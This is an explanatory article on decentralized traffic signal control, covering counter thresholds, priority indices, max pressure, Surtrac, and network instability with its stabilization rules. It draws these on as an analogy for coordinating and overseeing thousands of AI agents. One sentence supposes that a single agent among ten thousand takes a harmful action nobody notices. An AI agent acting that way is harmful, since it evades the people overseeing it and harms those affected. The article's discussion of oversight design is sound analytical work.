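# Decentralized traffic signal control and the oversight of many AI agents

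## What is being compared, and why look to traffic signals?

In decentralized traffic signal control, each intersection in a city times its own lights from local measurements instead of following a central computer. Engineers and physicists have studied it as a way to manage large systems, which can change faster than one decision-maker can gather information about them and respond. Organizations that use AI agents now face a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a series of actions with little step-by-step instruction, and some organizations run hundreds or thousands of them at once. At that scale, no single supervisor (the person, team or AI system that approves or reviews agents' actions) can inspect every action.

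Two runs from September 2026 give an idea of how many agents can be involved. The AI company Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude model had found an unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, put the number of agents at around 950. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, gives the underlying figure as 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, so the agents were not necessarily all working at once. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents one brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around a certain type of enzyme. One agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and the agents opened further tasks as they went. They filed 19 reports for people to read, about one for every fifty sessions.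 Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, say they wanted such a filter because expert inspection does not scale with databases that double every four years. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' own part as high-level direction only. By early October the discovery was causing controversy, according to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

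The other run was about ten times larger. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents settled a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The group that found the answer had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once, a figure that also appears in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The answer came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. Reading those messages at ten seconds each would take one person nearly four working years.

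Whoever sets up such a run has to choose which decisions to leave to the agents and which to give to a centre. Cities have faced the same choice with traffic signals for about a century. *Self-Organization in Traffic Lights* (Goel, Bush and Gershenson, 2017), a survey of the field, reports that Salt Lake City had interconnected signals by 1917 and Houston had an automatic system in 1922. Signals are convenient to study because each one does a simple job, engineers can measure the result in seconds of delay, and cities have tried nearly every degree of central control.

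### Phases, cycles and green waves

Suppose a main road crosses a side street at a set of lights. A phase is a period when one combination of movements, such as all traffic along the main road, has a green light. A cycle is one full run through the phases. If the main road gets 50 seconds of green, the side street gets 30, and each of the two changeovers takes 5, the cycle lasts 90 seconds. The changeovers let vehicles clear the junction before others enter it. Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, put them at 3 to 8 seconds each. The split is the division of the cycle among the phases. Here the main road gets 56%, the side street gets 33%, and the changeovers take the remaining 11%. A 45-second cycle would lose 22% to changeovers. A longer cycle loses a smaller share but keeps drivers waiting longer at red, so even an isolated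 intersection involves a compromise.

The offset is the delay between the start of the cycle at one intersection and its start at the next. If a second set of lights with the same timings is 400 metres down the main road, cars travelling at 50 km/h reach it in about 29 seconds. With an offset of 29 seconds, a platoon (a group of cars moving together) that sets off when the first lights turn green reaches the second lights just as they turn green. Repeating the offset along the road creates a green wave, in which the platoon passes one intersection after another without stopping.

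A green wave planned in this way suits one direction and one speed. With the timings above, the front of a platoon coming the other way reaches the first intersection 8 seconds after its green has ended and waits 32 seconds for the next one. Even in the favoured direction, a platoon travelling at 36 km/h falls another 11 seconds behind schedule with every block, so it reaches the sixth intersection about 55 seconds late, after the 50-second green has ended. *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights* (Gershenson, 2008) found in a simulation that as the streets filled up, average speed fell and cars could no longer keep up with the fixed green wave.

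### Who decides when the lights change

Under centralized control, one decision-maker collects information from every part of a system and sets what each part does. In the example, a computer in a control room receives vehicle counts from the whole city and sends the intersection its cycle length, split and offset. It can have data on a crowd leaving a stadium two kilometres away before the first car reaches the intersection. But the whole system depends on that computer and its connections. Goel and colleagues list scalability, resilience and latency (the lag between a change on the street and the response to it) as the weak points of central control. They also note that coordinating traffic lights is "EXP-complete", meaning that the time any exact method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. This rules out computing a perfect plan for a large city, whether control is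 central or local. It is not evidence that local rules come closer to a perfect plan than a good central approximation would.

Under decentralized control, each part makes its own decisions using local information, which may include messages from its neighbours. The controller in the roadside cabinet counts cars on its own approaches and changes the lights without waiting for an instruction. It can respond within seconds, but it has no information about the stadium until the queue forms.

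Self-organizing control is decentralized control in which system-wide order, such as a green wave, arises from local rules without anyone planning it or choosing the 29-second offset. One signal releases a platoon, the approaching platoon triggers the next signal to change, and under suitable rules the signals become coordinated. In Gershenson's working definition, the parts produce the overall behaviour by interacting, and no single part, small group or hierarchy imposes it. Decentralization alone does not guarantee such order, because every signal on a road could clear its own queue efficiently and still stop each platoon that the previous signal had let through.

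Under layered control, local parts act immediately within limits, while a slower central layer sets those limits and corrects problems that the local parts cannot detect. The central computer might fix the 90-second cycle and the 29-second offset, but let the roadside controller cut the side street's green from 30 seconds to 20 when few cars are waiting. OpenAI's run was organized somewhat like this. Agents could exchange messages within their own group. At a slower pace, staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents over from less promising problems, and used an AI tool called Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts.

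### Where existing systems stand

A fixed-time signal repeats a schedule that engineers calculated in advance. It belongs near the centralized end of the scale, even if the roadside controller has no connection to anything, because somebody elsewhere made all the decisions. The Urban Traffic Control System, for example, which the US Federal Highway Administration developed in the 1970s, optimized timings for average conditions and periodically downloaded schedules to each controller.

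An actuated signal is at the local end. It lengthens or shortens its phases when local detectors register vehicles, so it wastes less green time on an empty road. But its information is limited, and as Goel and colleagues point out, a single car arriving from a side road can stop a whole lane of fast traffic.

Two systems from the 1970s lie in between, and they still made up most American installations of adaptive control when Goel and colleagues wrote. SCOOT, the British Split Cycle Offset Optimization Technique, leans towards central control. It groups neighbouring junctions into a region and calculates timings for the whole region. A traffic model uses data from detectors upstream of the junctions to estimate the queues that small changes in timing would produce. Before each phase change, SCOOT decides whether to make the change 4 seconds earlier, 4 seconds later or as scheduled. It makes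 the same kind of choice about the offset once per cycle and about the cycle length every few minutes.

SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, gives more discretion to roadside controllers. A regional computer sets targets for cycle length, splits and offsets, but the controller at an intersection can extend a phase, end it early or skip it. SCATS groups intersections into subsystems, each with one critical intersection that determines the timing for the others. When a controller cuts a phase short, it adds the time saved to later phases so the whole subsystem keeps a common cycle.

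The main measurement in SCATS is the degree of saturation, which is the green time that traffic actually uses divided by the green time available. It is a form of utilization, the share of available capacity in use. If cars on the main road use 45 of their 50 seconds of green and cars on the side street use 15 of their 30, the degrees of saturation are 0.9 and 0.5. SCATS is designed to equalize them at the critical intersection, and moving 10 seconds of green from the side street to the main road brings both to 0.75. This is a rule of thumb for dividing green time, and SCATS does not explicitly minimize delay or the number of stops.

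SCATS is layered by the definitions used here, because the regional computer sets the targets within which each controller works, though Goel and colleagues call its architecture decentralized. RHODES, a later American system, has three explicit layers. The top one estimates the load on every road from slowly changing data, the middle one adjusts timings for platoons of vehicles on the main arteries, and the lowest one responds to individual vehicles at an intersection. Most real systems are similar mixtures of central and local control. A study that reports better results for "decentralized" signals may have compared them with a fixed schedule, SCOOT or something else, and beating a fixed schedule is little evidence that they would beat central control that adapts.

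### Adaptation or optimization

Much of the case for more local control comes from Gershenson's paper, which first appeared in 2005. It argues that traffic is a problem of adaptation, not optimization. A plan is optimal for a given pattern of traffic, but the pattern keeps changing. When a stadium or a financial district empties, the plan is wrong, and police officers often have to override the lights and direct cars by hand. Gershenson proposed simple rules by which each signal responds to the cars approaching it, without communicating with other signals. The simplest rule came from a programming error made while testing another method.

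This argument has two steps that need separate support. Constant change is a reason to adapt, but a central computer can adapt too, as SCOOT does, and Gershenson acknowledges that modern systems normally do it that way. The step from adaptive control to local control depends on a further claim, that searching all the possible settings for a city takes too much computation to be feasible. That is a good objection to exact optimization but a weaker one to a central system that only makes small corrections.

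Gershenson's evidence came from simulations, the first of which used a ten-by-ten grid of streets where cars drove in only two directions and never turned. The self-organizing rules did well in light and moderate traffic. In very dense traffic, the best method was the crudest, which changed every light in the city at the same time. Gershenson describes the model as very abstract and says that more realistic simulations and pilot studies would be needed before any use on real streets.

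Lämmer and Helbing took up the idea with a more detailed model of traffic flow, starting from how pedestrians behave. When two crowds meet at a narrow passage, the direction of flow alternates without anyone directing it, because the larger crowd builds up more pressure and pushes through until the balance shifts. In their scheme, vehicles put a similar pressure on the lights. Each signal optimizes locally, forecasting arrivals over a short horizon and giving priority to the flow where a green light would save the most waiting. A second rule is meant to keep queues from growing out of control. The aim was to come close to the best operation for actual traffic most of the time, instead of finding the exact optimum for assumed traffic that never quite occurs.

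Lämmer and Helbing also suggested that similar methods could coordinate logistics and production, though their simulations were of road traffic. The comparison with organizations starts from this suggestion, since goods queue for a machine, and files for an official, much as cars do at a signal. Both papers are much older than present-day AI agents, so extending the comparison to agents needs its own evidence.

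### Coordination and oversight

Coordination means getting agents to work together by dividing up a task, passing on results and avoiding duplicate work. Oversight means watching agents and intervening when something is wrong. Both runs described above needed coordination and oversight. In the DNA search, agents coordinated by opening new tasks for one another, while reviewing agents and the people who read the 19 reports provided oversight. At OpenAI, agents coordinated through messages within their groups, and the company used monitoring and isolation as safeguards. A team can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, ten thousand agents could share out a problem without any waste while one of them took a harmful action that nobody noticed.

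Research on traffic signals is mainly about coordination. Its usual measures, such as travel time, waiting time and the number of stopped cars, show whether intersections work well together. Signal systems do have some oversight. SCATS, for example, alerts staff to faulty signals and logs every manual intervention. But the faults are mostly broken equipment, which a controller does not try to hide. If intersections can manage without a central coordinator, that is evidence about how agents might share work, but only indirect evidence about who should check that work. The closest link between traffic and oversight is the queue. Cases pile up in front of a busy reviewer as cars do at a red light, and utilization can be measured for both the reviewer and the intersection.

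## How do traffic signals coordinate without a central controller?

Without a central computer, a traffic signal can get information about the rest of the city only from the vehicles that reach it and from messages that neighbouring signals send. Engineers have proposed many rules for turning that information into green time. In *A Taxonomy of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Shams, Emtenan and Day (2023) sorted 88 adaptive control methods, some central and some local. They call the order that self-organizing signals produce "emergent coordination" and trace the idea to a 1966 paper on actuated signals, which described a possible "platoon carryover effect" but did not demonstrate it.

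Four local methods differ in how much information signals exchange, from none in the simplest to forecasts based on each signal's own plans in the most elaborate. None of the four relies on the fixed cycle length and offset that produce a planned green wave.

### A counter and a threshold

Gershenson's rule needs little more than a counter at each intersection. At every time step, the controller adds the number of cars approaching the red light, moving or stopped, to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, the lights switch and the counter resets to zero. The controller counts the same cars again at each step, so the total reflects both how many there are and how long they have been there. With the threshold of 41 that Gershenson used in simulations, one car gets a green light after 41 steps, five cars after nine and ten cars after five.

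This difference makes cars bunch together. A single car usually has to stop, which gives others time to catch up. The larger group then triggers the next light sooner, and a large enough group triggers it before arriving. In Gershenson's first simulation, intersections were about 16 car lengths apart and cars moved one car length per step. Three cars driving in a row bring the counter to 41 in about 15 steps, so the light changes just before the leading car reaches it. Two cars would need 21 steps and have to stop. Gershenson compared the rule with a method that counted only stationary cars, so every group had to stop before it could trigger a green light.

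In heavy traffic the basic rule fails because the counter reaches the threshold almost at once, so the lights keep switching and break up platoons. Gershenson therefore added a minimum green time, which was 20 steps in the simulation. Two more conditions control the size of platoons. The controller does not end a green light while a car is within four car lengths of it, since that car may be the tail of a platoon. It ignores this condition, and can split the platoon, when more than three cars are approaching the green light, because otherwise a long platoon could hold up the crossing street until it had passed.

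Gershenson, Seung-Bae Cools and Bart D'Hooghe later applied the rule to a simulated avenue in Brussels, where each time step was one second. The best settings there were a minimum green time of five seconds and a threshold of 5 or 10, so the right values depend on the street.

The signals affect one another only through the cars, which Gershenson compares to the way social insects coordinate by altering their surroundings.

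In the first simulation, this was sometimes enough to let every platoon drive on without stopping. A red light delayed a platoon and so shifted its timing relative to the platoons on the crossing streets, while a platoon with a clear path kept its timing. The shifts continued until no two platoons needed the same crossing at once. Gershenson repeatedly reset the lights, and the pattern came back. But cars that left one edge of this grid re-entered at the opposite edge. When Gershenson let cars turn or leave, the perfect pattern disappeared, although the rule still formed platoons and kept them moving. The rule therefore forms platoons more dependably than it prevents all stops.

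### Weighing one queue against another

Lämmer and Helbing replace the counter with a short forecast. The controller calculates a priority index for each flow of traffic at the intersection and gives the green light to the flow with the highest:

priority index = n / (p + s + g)

Here n is the number of vehicles the signal could serve in the coming green phase, including those already in the queue, those that will join before the queue clears, and any platoon that will arrive right behind them. g is the green time needed to clear them all, and s is the remaining setup time, the changeover before the light can turn green.

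The last term, p, is a penalty for interrupting the flow that has the green light now. If the light switches away too early, the remaining vehicles in that flow must later wait through another changeover. The penalty is this extra wait, averaged over those vehicles. It lies between zero and one setup time, and it is zero for the flow that already has the green. The index is therefore the number of vehicles served per second, after allowing for the time lost in switching.

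Suppose flow 1 has the green light and still has 6 vehicles to clear, which will take 12 seconds. Its setup is over and it has no penalty, so its index is 6/12, or 0.5. On a one-lane crossing street, 10 vehicles are waiting. They need 20 seconds to clear, the setup takes 5 seconds and the penalty is 3 seconds, so their index is 10/28, or 0.36. This is lower than 0.5, so flow 1 keeps the green light. If the crossing street has two lanes, 20 vehicles can clear in the same 20 seconds. The index is then 20/28, or 0.71, and the light switches.

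Lämmer and Helbing derived the index by comparing waiting times directly, and that comparison gives the same answers. If flow 1 finishes first, the 10 vehicles on the one-lane street wait 12 seconds longer, which adds 120 vehicle-seconds. If the light switches at once, the 6 vehicles in flow 1 wait for 5 seconds of setup and 20 seconds of clearing, plus an average of 3 seconds for the extra changeover. That adds 6 × 28, or 168 vehicle-seconds, so staying is better. With 20 vehicles on a two-lane street, staying adds 240 vehicle-seconds and switching still adds 168, so switching is better.

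The number of lanes affects the index because it determines the saturation flow, the highest rate at which a queue can drive off during a green light. In these examples it is one vehicle every two seconds per lane. A one-lane flow with a green light therefore keeps an index of 0.5 until its queue has gone. A competing one-lane flow always scores less than 0.5, however many vehicles are waiting, because the setup and the penalty add to its time. A competing two-lane flow with the same setup and penalty exceeds 0.5 with only nine vehicles. Because the index can favour wide roads, Lämmer and Helbing added a second rule that overrides it when a queue becomes critical.

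The derivation also simplifies the intersection by assuming that only one flow can have a green light at a time, that the share of vehicles that will turn each way is known, and that nothing on the road ahead holds up vehicles leaving the intersection. The controller leaves out vehicles too far away to count towards n, but it repeats the calculation continually and includes them as they come closer.

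### How a green wave forms

The controller starts to count a vehicle when it comes within the anticipation range, which is the distance a vehicle covers in the time the signal would need to complete the setup and clear the existing queue. Vehicles within this range are counted because they will reach the stop line before the queue has cleared. To predict arrivals, the controller needs the time each vehicle entered the road, the length of the road and the speed at which vehicles can drive.

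Suppose flow 1 again has the green light, with its index of 0.5. Four vehicles are waiting on a two-lane main road and need 4 seconds to clear. With the same setup time and penalty as before, their index is 4/12, or 0.33, which is lower than flow 1's, so they keep waiting. Serving them would take 5 seconds of setup and 4 seconds of clearing, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 125 metres in those 9 seconds.

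Now a dense platoon of 12 vehicles approaches. It has no effect until its first car is 125 metres away. At that point, n jumps from 4 to 16 and the clearing time from 4 seconds to 16. The index rises to 16/24, or 0.67, and the controller starts the changeover. The light turns green 5 seconds later, and the four waiting cars drive off in the next 4 seconds. The platoon reaches the stop line just as the last of them leaves, and passes without stopping.

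If the previous lights are 400 metres back, the platoon takes about 29 seconds to arrive. These lights turn green about 25 seconds after it sets off, so the four waiting cars can start moving before it reaches them. With a fixed offset of 29 seconds, planned for an empty road, the platoon would have to brake behind those cars. Here the offset would be 29 seconds only if no cars were waiting. Each platoon that gets through can trigger the next set of lights in the same way, so a green wave can extend along a road without anyone planning it.

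A wave does not always form. With only three vehicles in the platoon, the index would have risen to 7/15, or 0.47, and the platoon would have had to stop. Lämmer and Helbing accept such a stop when it saves more waiting on the other street than it adds for the platoon.

They also looked for signs of coordination in a simulated network of 81 intersections with roads of irregular length. The intervals between successive green phases for the same flow clustered around multiples of about 18 seconds, although nobody had set a cycle. They take this as evidence that the signals had synchronized. The evidence is indirect, because the intervals don't show how many platoons passed several lights without stopping.

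### Max pressure

The priority index depends on traffic on the approach roads, and max pressure also takes account of the road ahead. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces max pressure to a 1992 paper by Tassiulas and Ephremides on radio networks, which relay packets of data from node to node. Under their rule, the network activates the links where the queue at the sending node exceeds the queue at the receiving node by the most. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues in 2012 and Pravin Varaiya in 2013 independently adapted the idea to traffic signals.

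The controller begins with movements. A movement takes vehicles from one road, l, to another, m. If x(l, m) is the number of vehicles waiting to make it, its weight is:

w(l, m) = x(l, m) − Σₚ r(m, p) · x(m, p)

The sum covers the queues on road m that these vehicles may join next. The turning ratio r(m, p) is the share of vehicles on road m that continue to road p, so the controller subtracts an average of these queues, weighted by how likely the vehicles are to join each one. If road m leads out of the network, the controller subtracts nothing.

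The controller then multiplies each weight by the movement's saturation flow, c(l, m), and adds up the results for all the movements that a phase serves:

pressure of a phase = Σ c(l, m) · w(l, m)

The phase with the highest pressure gets the green light until the next decision.

For example, 12 vehicles on a two-lane main road are waiting to go straight. On the next road, 8 vehicles are waiting to go straight, 1 to turn left and 1 to turn right. If 80% of vehicles there go straight and 10% turn each way, the weighted average of those queues is 6.6. The weight of the main-road movement is 12 − 6.6, or 5.4, and with a saturation flow of one vehicle per second its pressure is also 5.4. On the one-lane side street, 8 vehicles are waiting and the road beyond is empty. With a saturation flow of 0.5 vehicles per second, their pressure is 8 × 0.5, or 4, so the main road gets the green light. If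 the queue of 8 on the next road grows to 12, the main road's pressure falls to 2.2 and the side street gets the green light. The main road's queue has not changed, but sending its vehicles forward would now achieve less because the queue ahead is longer.

Varaiya proved that max pressure has a property called maximum stability, which means that it keeps the long-run average queue finite for every feasible demand, even though the controller has no information about the demand. A demand is feasible if some division of green time gives every movement more capacity than its average traffic needs. If a two-lane road receives 0.5 vehicles per second and can discharge 1, it needs more than 50% of the green time. A one-lane side street that receives 0.2 and can discharge 0.5 needs more than 40%. Together they need a little over 90%, which is feasible. If the side street received 0.3 vehicles per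 second, it would need more than 60%, and no controller could keep both queues from growing.

The proof measures congestion by the sum of the squares of all the queue lengths. If a vehicle moves from a queue of 12 to a queue of 4, the sum of their squares falls from 160 to 146, a drop of 14. Moving a vehicle from a queue of 12 to one of 10 lowers the sum by only 2. Vehicles reduce this measure most when they move from long queues to short ones, which is why the rule is based on differences. Varaiya showed that with any feasible demand, the expected change in the sum from one step to the next is at most k − ε|X|, where k and ε are positive constants and |X| is the square root of the sum. When the queues are long enough, the expected change is negative, so the queues tend to shrink. It follows that the average of |X| over time is at most k/ε.

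That limit can be large, especially when demand is close to capacity and ε is therefore small. The theorem guarantees finite queues but not short waits. It also depends on several assumptions that Al Asif and colleagues list:

- A vehicle that leaves one queue joins the next within the same time step, so the model leaves out driving time.
- Queues take up no space, so a road can never be too full to accept another vehicle.
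- Every turning movement has its own queue, although on many real streets cars going straight and cars turning share a lane.
- Average turning ratios are known and stay the same whatever the signals do, although real drivers change their routes to avoid a jam.

Al Asif and colleagues add that a radio network can switch links with negligible loss, while a traffic signal loses time at every changeover. They conclude that the rule would not remain optimal if it were applied to roads unchanged.

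The assumption about space is probably the most serious, because a queue that reaches back to the previous intersection can block traffic there. Researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. According to Al Asif and colleagues, Li and Jabari proved in 2019 that a modified rule keeps queues on the entry roads finite even when roads inside the network have limited room, though their model still assumes unlimited room on the entry roads. *Back-pressure traffic signal control with unknown routing rates* (2014) extends the basic theorem to networks where vehicles can enter or leave at any intersection. Even with its assumptions, the theorem offers more than the self-organizing approach could at the time, when there were only heuristic arguments for that approach's stability, according to *Decentralized Signal Control for Urban Road Networks* (2013).

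### Surtrac and the exchange of plans

Under the three methods so far, the controller chooses which flow to serve now, whereas Surtrac (Scalable Urban Traffic Control) plans a whole sequence of green phases. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Surtrac and installed it at nine intersections in Pittsburgh in 2012. A small computer in the cabinet at each intersection repeats the following steps as often as once per second (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013, *SURTRAC*).

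1. Detectors at the stop line and at the far end of each approach road register the vehicles on their way.
2. The computer groups these vehicles into clusters, which are either queues or platoons.
3. It treats each cluster as a job and the intersection as a machine that can do one job at a time, and searches for the order that causes the least total delay.
4. It carries out the first part of this schedule, by extending the current green phase or moving on to the next.
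5. It sends its neighbours a forecast of the vehicles that the schedule will release towards them.

Clustering keeps the search small. If 12 vehicles are approaching on one street and 8 on another, there are 125,970 orders in which they could cross without overtaking. If they form three clusters on the first street and two on the second, there are only 10. The computer also compares partial schedules that serve the same clusters and end with the same phase, and keeps only the one with the least delay. In the most demanding simulation in *Schedule-Driven Coordination for Real-Time Traffic Network Control* (Xie, Smith and Barlow, 2012), a decision took about 14 microseconds on average.

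The forecasts let each intersection plan further ahead. Suppose one intersection is due to release a cluster of 10 vehicles in 15 seconds, and 80% of vehicles there go straight on. The computer at the next intersection adds 29 seconds of driving time and plans for 8 vehicles to arrive in 44 seconds. It then includes those vehicles in its own forecast, so information about a cluster can travel several intersections ahead of it.

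Forecasting further ahead does not always help, however. Xie and colleagues simulated a grid of 25 closely spaced intersections and varied how many extra seconds of traffic the forecasts covered. In the heaviest traffic, waiting times were lowest at 15 seconds, about the time it took to drive two blocks, and higher at 30 seconds, perhaps because the forecasts had become less certain.

The forecasts are correct only if the neighbours keep to their schedules, which they can change every second. Xie and colleagues call the resulting disruption "nervousness". One cause was that the planning step ignored the maximum green time, so a computer could forecast a long platoon and then have to split it. The next intersection would then have a plan for vehicles that did not arrive. In the improved version, the computer splits such platoons before it sends the forecast. The improved version also has a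 rule for roads that are about to overflow: the intersection at the downstream end cuts its current phase short to make room, even though this delays some of its own traffic. Both changes reduced waiting times in the simulation.

### What signals share and what people set

The four methods need different information and leave different choices to engineers.

| Method | Signals measure | Signals send to neighbours | People set |
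|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | Cars approaching the red light and cars close to the green light | Nothing | Threshold, minimum green time and the two limits that control platoon size |
| Priority index | Vehicles entering and leaving each approach road | No plans, though neighbours could supply counts of vehicles on their way | Setup times, and the desired and maximum intervals between green phases |
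| Max pressure | Queues for each movement, on the approach roads and the roads beyond | Queue lengths | Permitted phases, turning ratios, saturation flows and the time between decisions |
| Surtrac | Vehicles at the stop line and at the far end of each approach road | Detector data and expected outflows | Minimum and maximum green times, yellow times, order of phases and how far ahead to plan |

Shams and colleagues distinguish between using information from other intersections and controlling them. All four methods use the information but leave each intersection in control of its own signals. A Surtrac intersection, for example, sends the next one a forecast of the traffic to expect, and the next one decides how to respond. Intersections also communicate only with their direct neighbours. *Using Bi-Directional Information Exchange to Improve Decentralized Schedule-Driven Traffic Control*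 (Hu and Smith, 2019) describes this restriction as a way to keep coordination scalable, since an intersection with four neighbours exchanges messages with only those four, however many signals the city has.

The settings in the last column still matter. Gershenson tried to make signals adjust their own parameters as traffic density changed, but the early results were discouraging. In the Brussels simulation, however, the rule worked well with a wide range of settings, so engineers may not need to find exact values. Lämmer and Helbing leave only two parameters to adjust, both in the overriding rule, not the index. For a single intersection, they chose a desired interval of 120 seconds between green phases and a maximum of 180, partly because drivers who wait too long are more likely to run a red light. In Pittsburgh, the ordinary signal controller still enforced safety limits such as minimum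 and maximum green times, and Surtrac could allocate green time only within those limits.

People also decide how much each road user's waiting counts. In their basic form, all four methods count vehicles rather than passengers, so a full bus counts the same as a car with one person in it. Gershenson suggests giving buses and emergency vehicles a larger weight in the counter and letting pedestrians add to it by pressing a button.

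## Why can well-run intersections make a network fail?

A signal can clear its own queues as fast as possible and still help to jam the next intersection. *Dynamic instabilities and stabilization methods in distributed real-time scheduling of manufacturing systems* (Kumar and Seidman, 1990) gave early examples of the same problem in factories. Machines chose their next job by local rules, parts travelled in loops between the machines, and the stock of waiting parts grew without limit. Lämmer and Helbing reproduced the problem with traffic lights, which is one reason their method does not rely on the priority index alone.

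The networks in these examples are unstable, meaning that queues keep growing even though demand is below capacity. Each signal follows a clearing policy, keeping a street green until its queue is gone and then switching to another street where cars are waiting. At an isolated intersection of two streets, a suitable clearing policy is stable and minimizes waiting times. But when Lämmer and Helbing simulated two such intersections next to each other, with 1,100 vehicles per hour in each direction, the queues kept growing.

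### One cycle of the Kumar-Seidman problem

Eastbound traffic enters on street 1, passes the west signal, continues on street 2 and leaves through the east signal. Westbound traffic enters on street 3, passes the east signal, continues on street 4 and leaves through the west signal. The west signal therefore alternates between streets 1 and 4, and the east signal between streets 2 and 3.

Suppose 1,080 vehicles per hour, or 0.3 per second, arrive from each side. The entry streets, 1 and 3, have two lanes and can discharge 1 vehicle per second. The exit streets, 2 and 4, have one lane and can discharge 0.5 per second. At each intersection, the entry street therefore needs a green light 30% of the time and the exit street 60%, which leaves 10% spare. For simplicity, changeovers and driving between the intersections take no time.

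| Time | Street 1 | Street 2 | Street 3 | Street 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 s | 0 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 s | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 143 s | 13 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 250 s | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, 20 cars are waiting on street 1. The west signal turns green for them, and the queue is gone after 29 seconds. But these cars reach street 2 twice as fast as they can leave it, so by then 14 of them are waiting at the east signal. That signal keeps street 2 green until second 100, because cars keep arriving from street 1 while the queue clears.

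Street 3 has a red light all this time, so no cars get through to street 4, which is "starved of input", in Kumar and Seidman's phrase. With no cars waiting on street 4, the west signal leaves street 1 green for another 71 seconds, although only 0.3 cars per second are using a road that could carry 1 per second.

By second 100, 30 cars are waiting on street 3. Both signals then switch, and the same thing happens in the other direction. The east signal wastes its green time on street 3 while the west signal clears street 4, and cars collect on street 1. At second 250, 45 cars are waiting there, up from 20. After two more cycles, the queue reaches about 228.

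The wasted green times get longer too. In Lämmer and Helbing's simulation, they ran from second 20 to 45, then from second 70 to 130, and so on. *Instability of LIFO Queueing Networks* (2021) proves that a related network, in which servers take the newest job first, is unstable, and finds the same pattern. The network typically ends each cycle in a state that is roughly a multiple of the one it started in, with its two halves swapped.

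### Why spare capacity does not prevent it

The growth rate follows from a short calculation. Let X be the queue on the entry street, λ the arrival rate and μ the rate at which the exit street can discharge. The exit street has to discharge the X cars that were waiting and the λt cars that arrive in the meantime, so it needs a time t for which μt = X + λt. This gives t = X/(μ − λ). During that time, λt cars collect on the other entry street, so

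next queue = X · λ/(μ − λ)

With λ = 0.3 and μ = 0.5, the factor is 1.5. It exceeds 1 whenever an exit street needs more than half of its intersection's time.

Streets 2 and 4 belong to different intersections, but in this cycle they never discharge cars at the same time, because clearing one cuts off the supply to the other. They share time as if they were at the same signal. Each needs 60% of that time, so together they need 120%. *Running in Circles* (2014) explains that such a pair forms a "virtual station", which imposes its own capacity limit. The formula does not include the capacity of the entry streets, so adding a third lane to streets 1 and 3 would reduce each intersection's utilization from 90% to 80% but would not change how the queues grow.

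Lämmer and Helbing name the clearing policy and a network that contains loops as the two conditions for the instability. A network has no loops if someone can number its intersections so that all traffic passes from lower numbers to higher ones. Street networks always contain loops, since there is always some way to drive from one intersection to another and back. When a signal releases a platoon, it affects when its neighbour can send one back, and so affects its own future arrivals. Lämmer and Helbing complain that engineers had tested many decentralized methods only at single intersections or in networks of one-way streets, where this effect can't be seen properly.

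Other local rules can cause the same problem. *From Local to Global Stability in Stochastic Processing Networks* (2012) describes the Rybko-Stolyar network, which has the same layout. It can become unstable if both servers always give priority to jobs that are about to leave, even though that seems like a sensible way to finish work. The network is still used as a test case, as in *Dynamic Control of a Make-to-Order Manufacturing System under Throughput Time Constraints* (2026), which runs it with each server 95% busy.

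No general test can find all such networks in advance. *On deciding stability of multiclass queueing networks under buffer priority scheduling policies* (2007) uses two Rybko-Stolyar networks to imitate the counters of a counter machine, a simple model of a computer. No procedure can predict for every such machine whether it will stop, so none can decide for every network with fixed priorities whether its queues will stay finite. A lighter load is not always safer, either. *Running in Circles* reports that Uriel Feige constructed a 20-node network that is stable when packets arrive at a rate below 1/3 or above 2/3 and unstable in between.

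Better forecasts would help only a little. Lämmer and Helbing estimate that a signal can hardly forecast arrivals further ahead than twice the driving time to its neighbour, or about 30 to 40 seconds on a typical street, because later arrivals depend on decisions the neighbour has not yet made. That is much shorter than the 250-second cycle described above. The same limit applies to a central computer if it responds flexibly to traffic.

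### A rule that overrides the local optimum

Lämmer and Helbing's remedy is a stabilization rule, which runs in the same roadside controller as the priority index. The controller keeps a list of streets that need green time soon. A street joins the list when the number of vehicles expected in its next green phase passes a critical size, and it leaves when its queue has cleared or it has used up a maximum green time. While any street is on the list, the controller serves the one that joined first. When the list is empty, the controller follows the priority index again. If the index alone keeps all queues below the critical size, the stabilization rule is never triggered.

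The critical size depends on how long the street has gone without service:

critical size = Q · T · (Tmax − z) / (Tmax − T)

Q is the average arrival rate. T is the desired interval between green phases, and Tmax is the maximum. z is the interval the street would have if its changeover began now, which is the red time so far plus the changeover time plus the green time needed to clear the queue.

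For a side street with 180 vehicles per hour, Q is 0.05 vehicles per second. If the desired interval T is 120 seconds and Tmax is 180, Q · T is 6, and the critical size is 12 vehicles at z = 60, 6 at z = 120, 3 at z = 150 and none at z = 180. If cars arrive at exactly the average rate, 6 will have come after 120 seconds, so the street gets its turn at the desired interval. If they arrive twice as fast, the rule takes effect at 90 seconds, when 9 vehicles have come. A single car on an otherwise empty street has to wait until z reaches 170. A similar threshold could decide when a supervisor has to look at an AI agent's waiting request.

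Tmax determines how closely the signal resembles a fixed-time one. If Tmax is just above T, the street gets a green light every T seconds, whatever the traffic. If Tmax is very large, only the number of vehicles matters, and a few cars could wait indefinitely.

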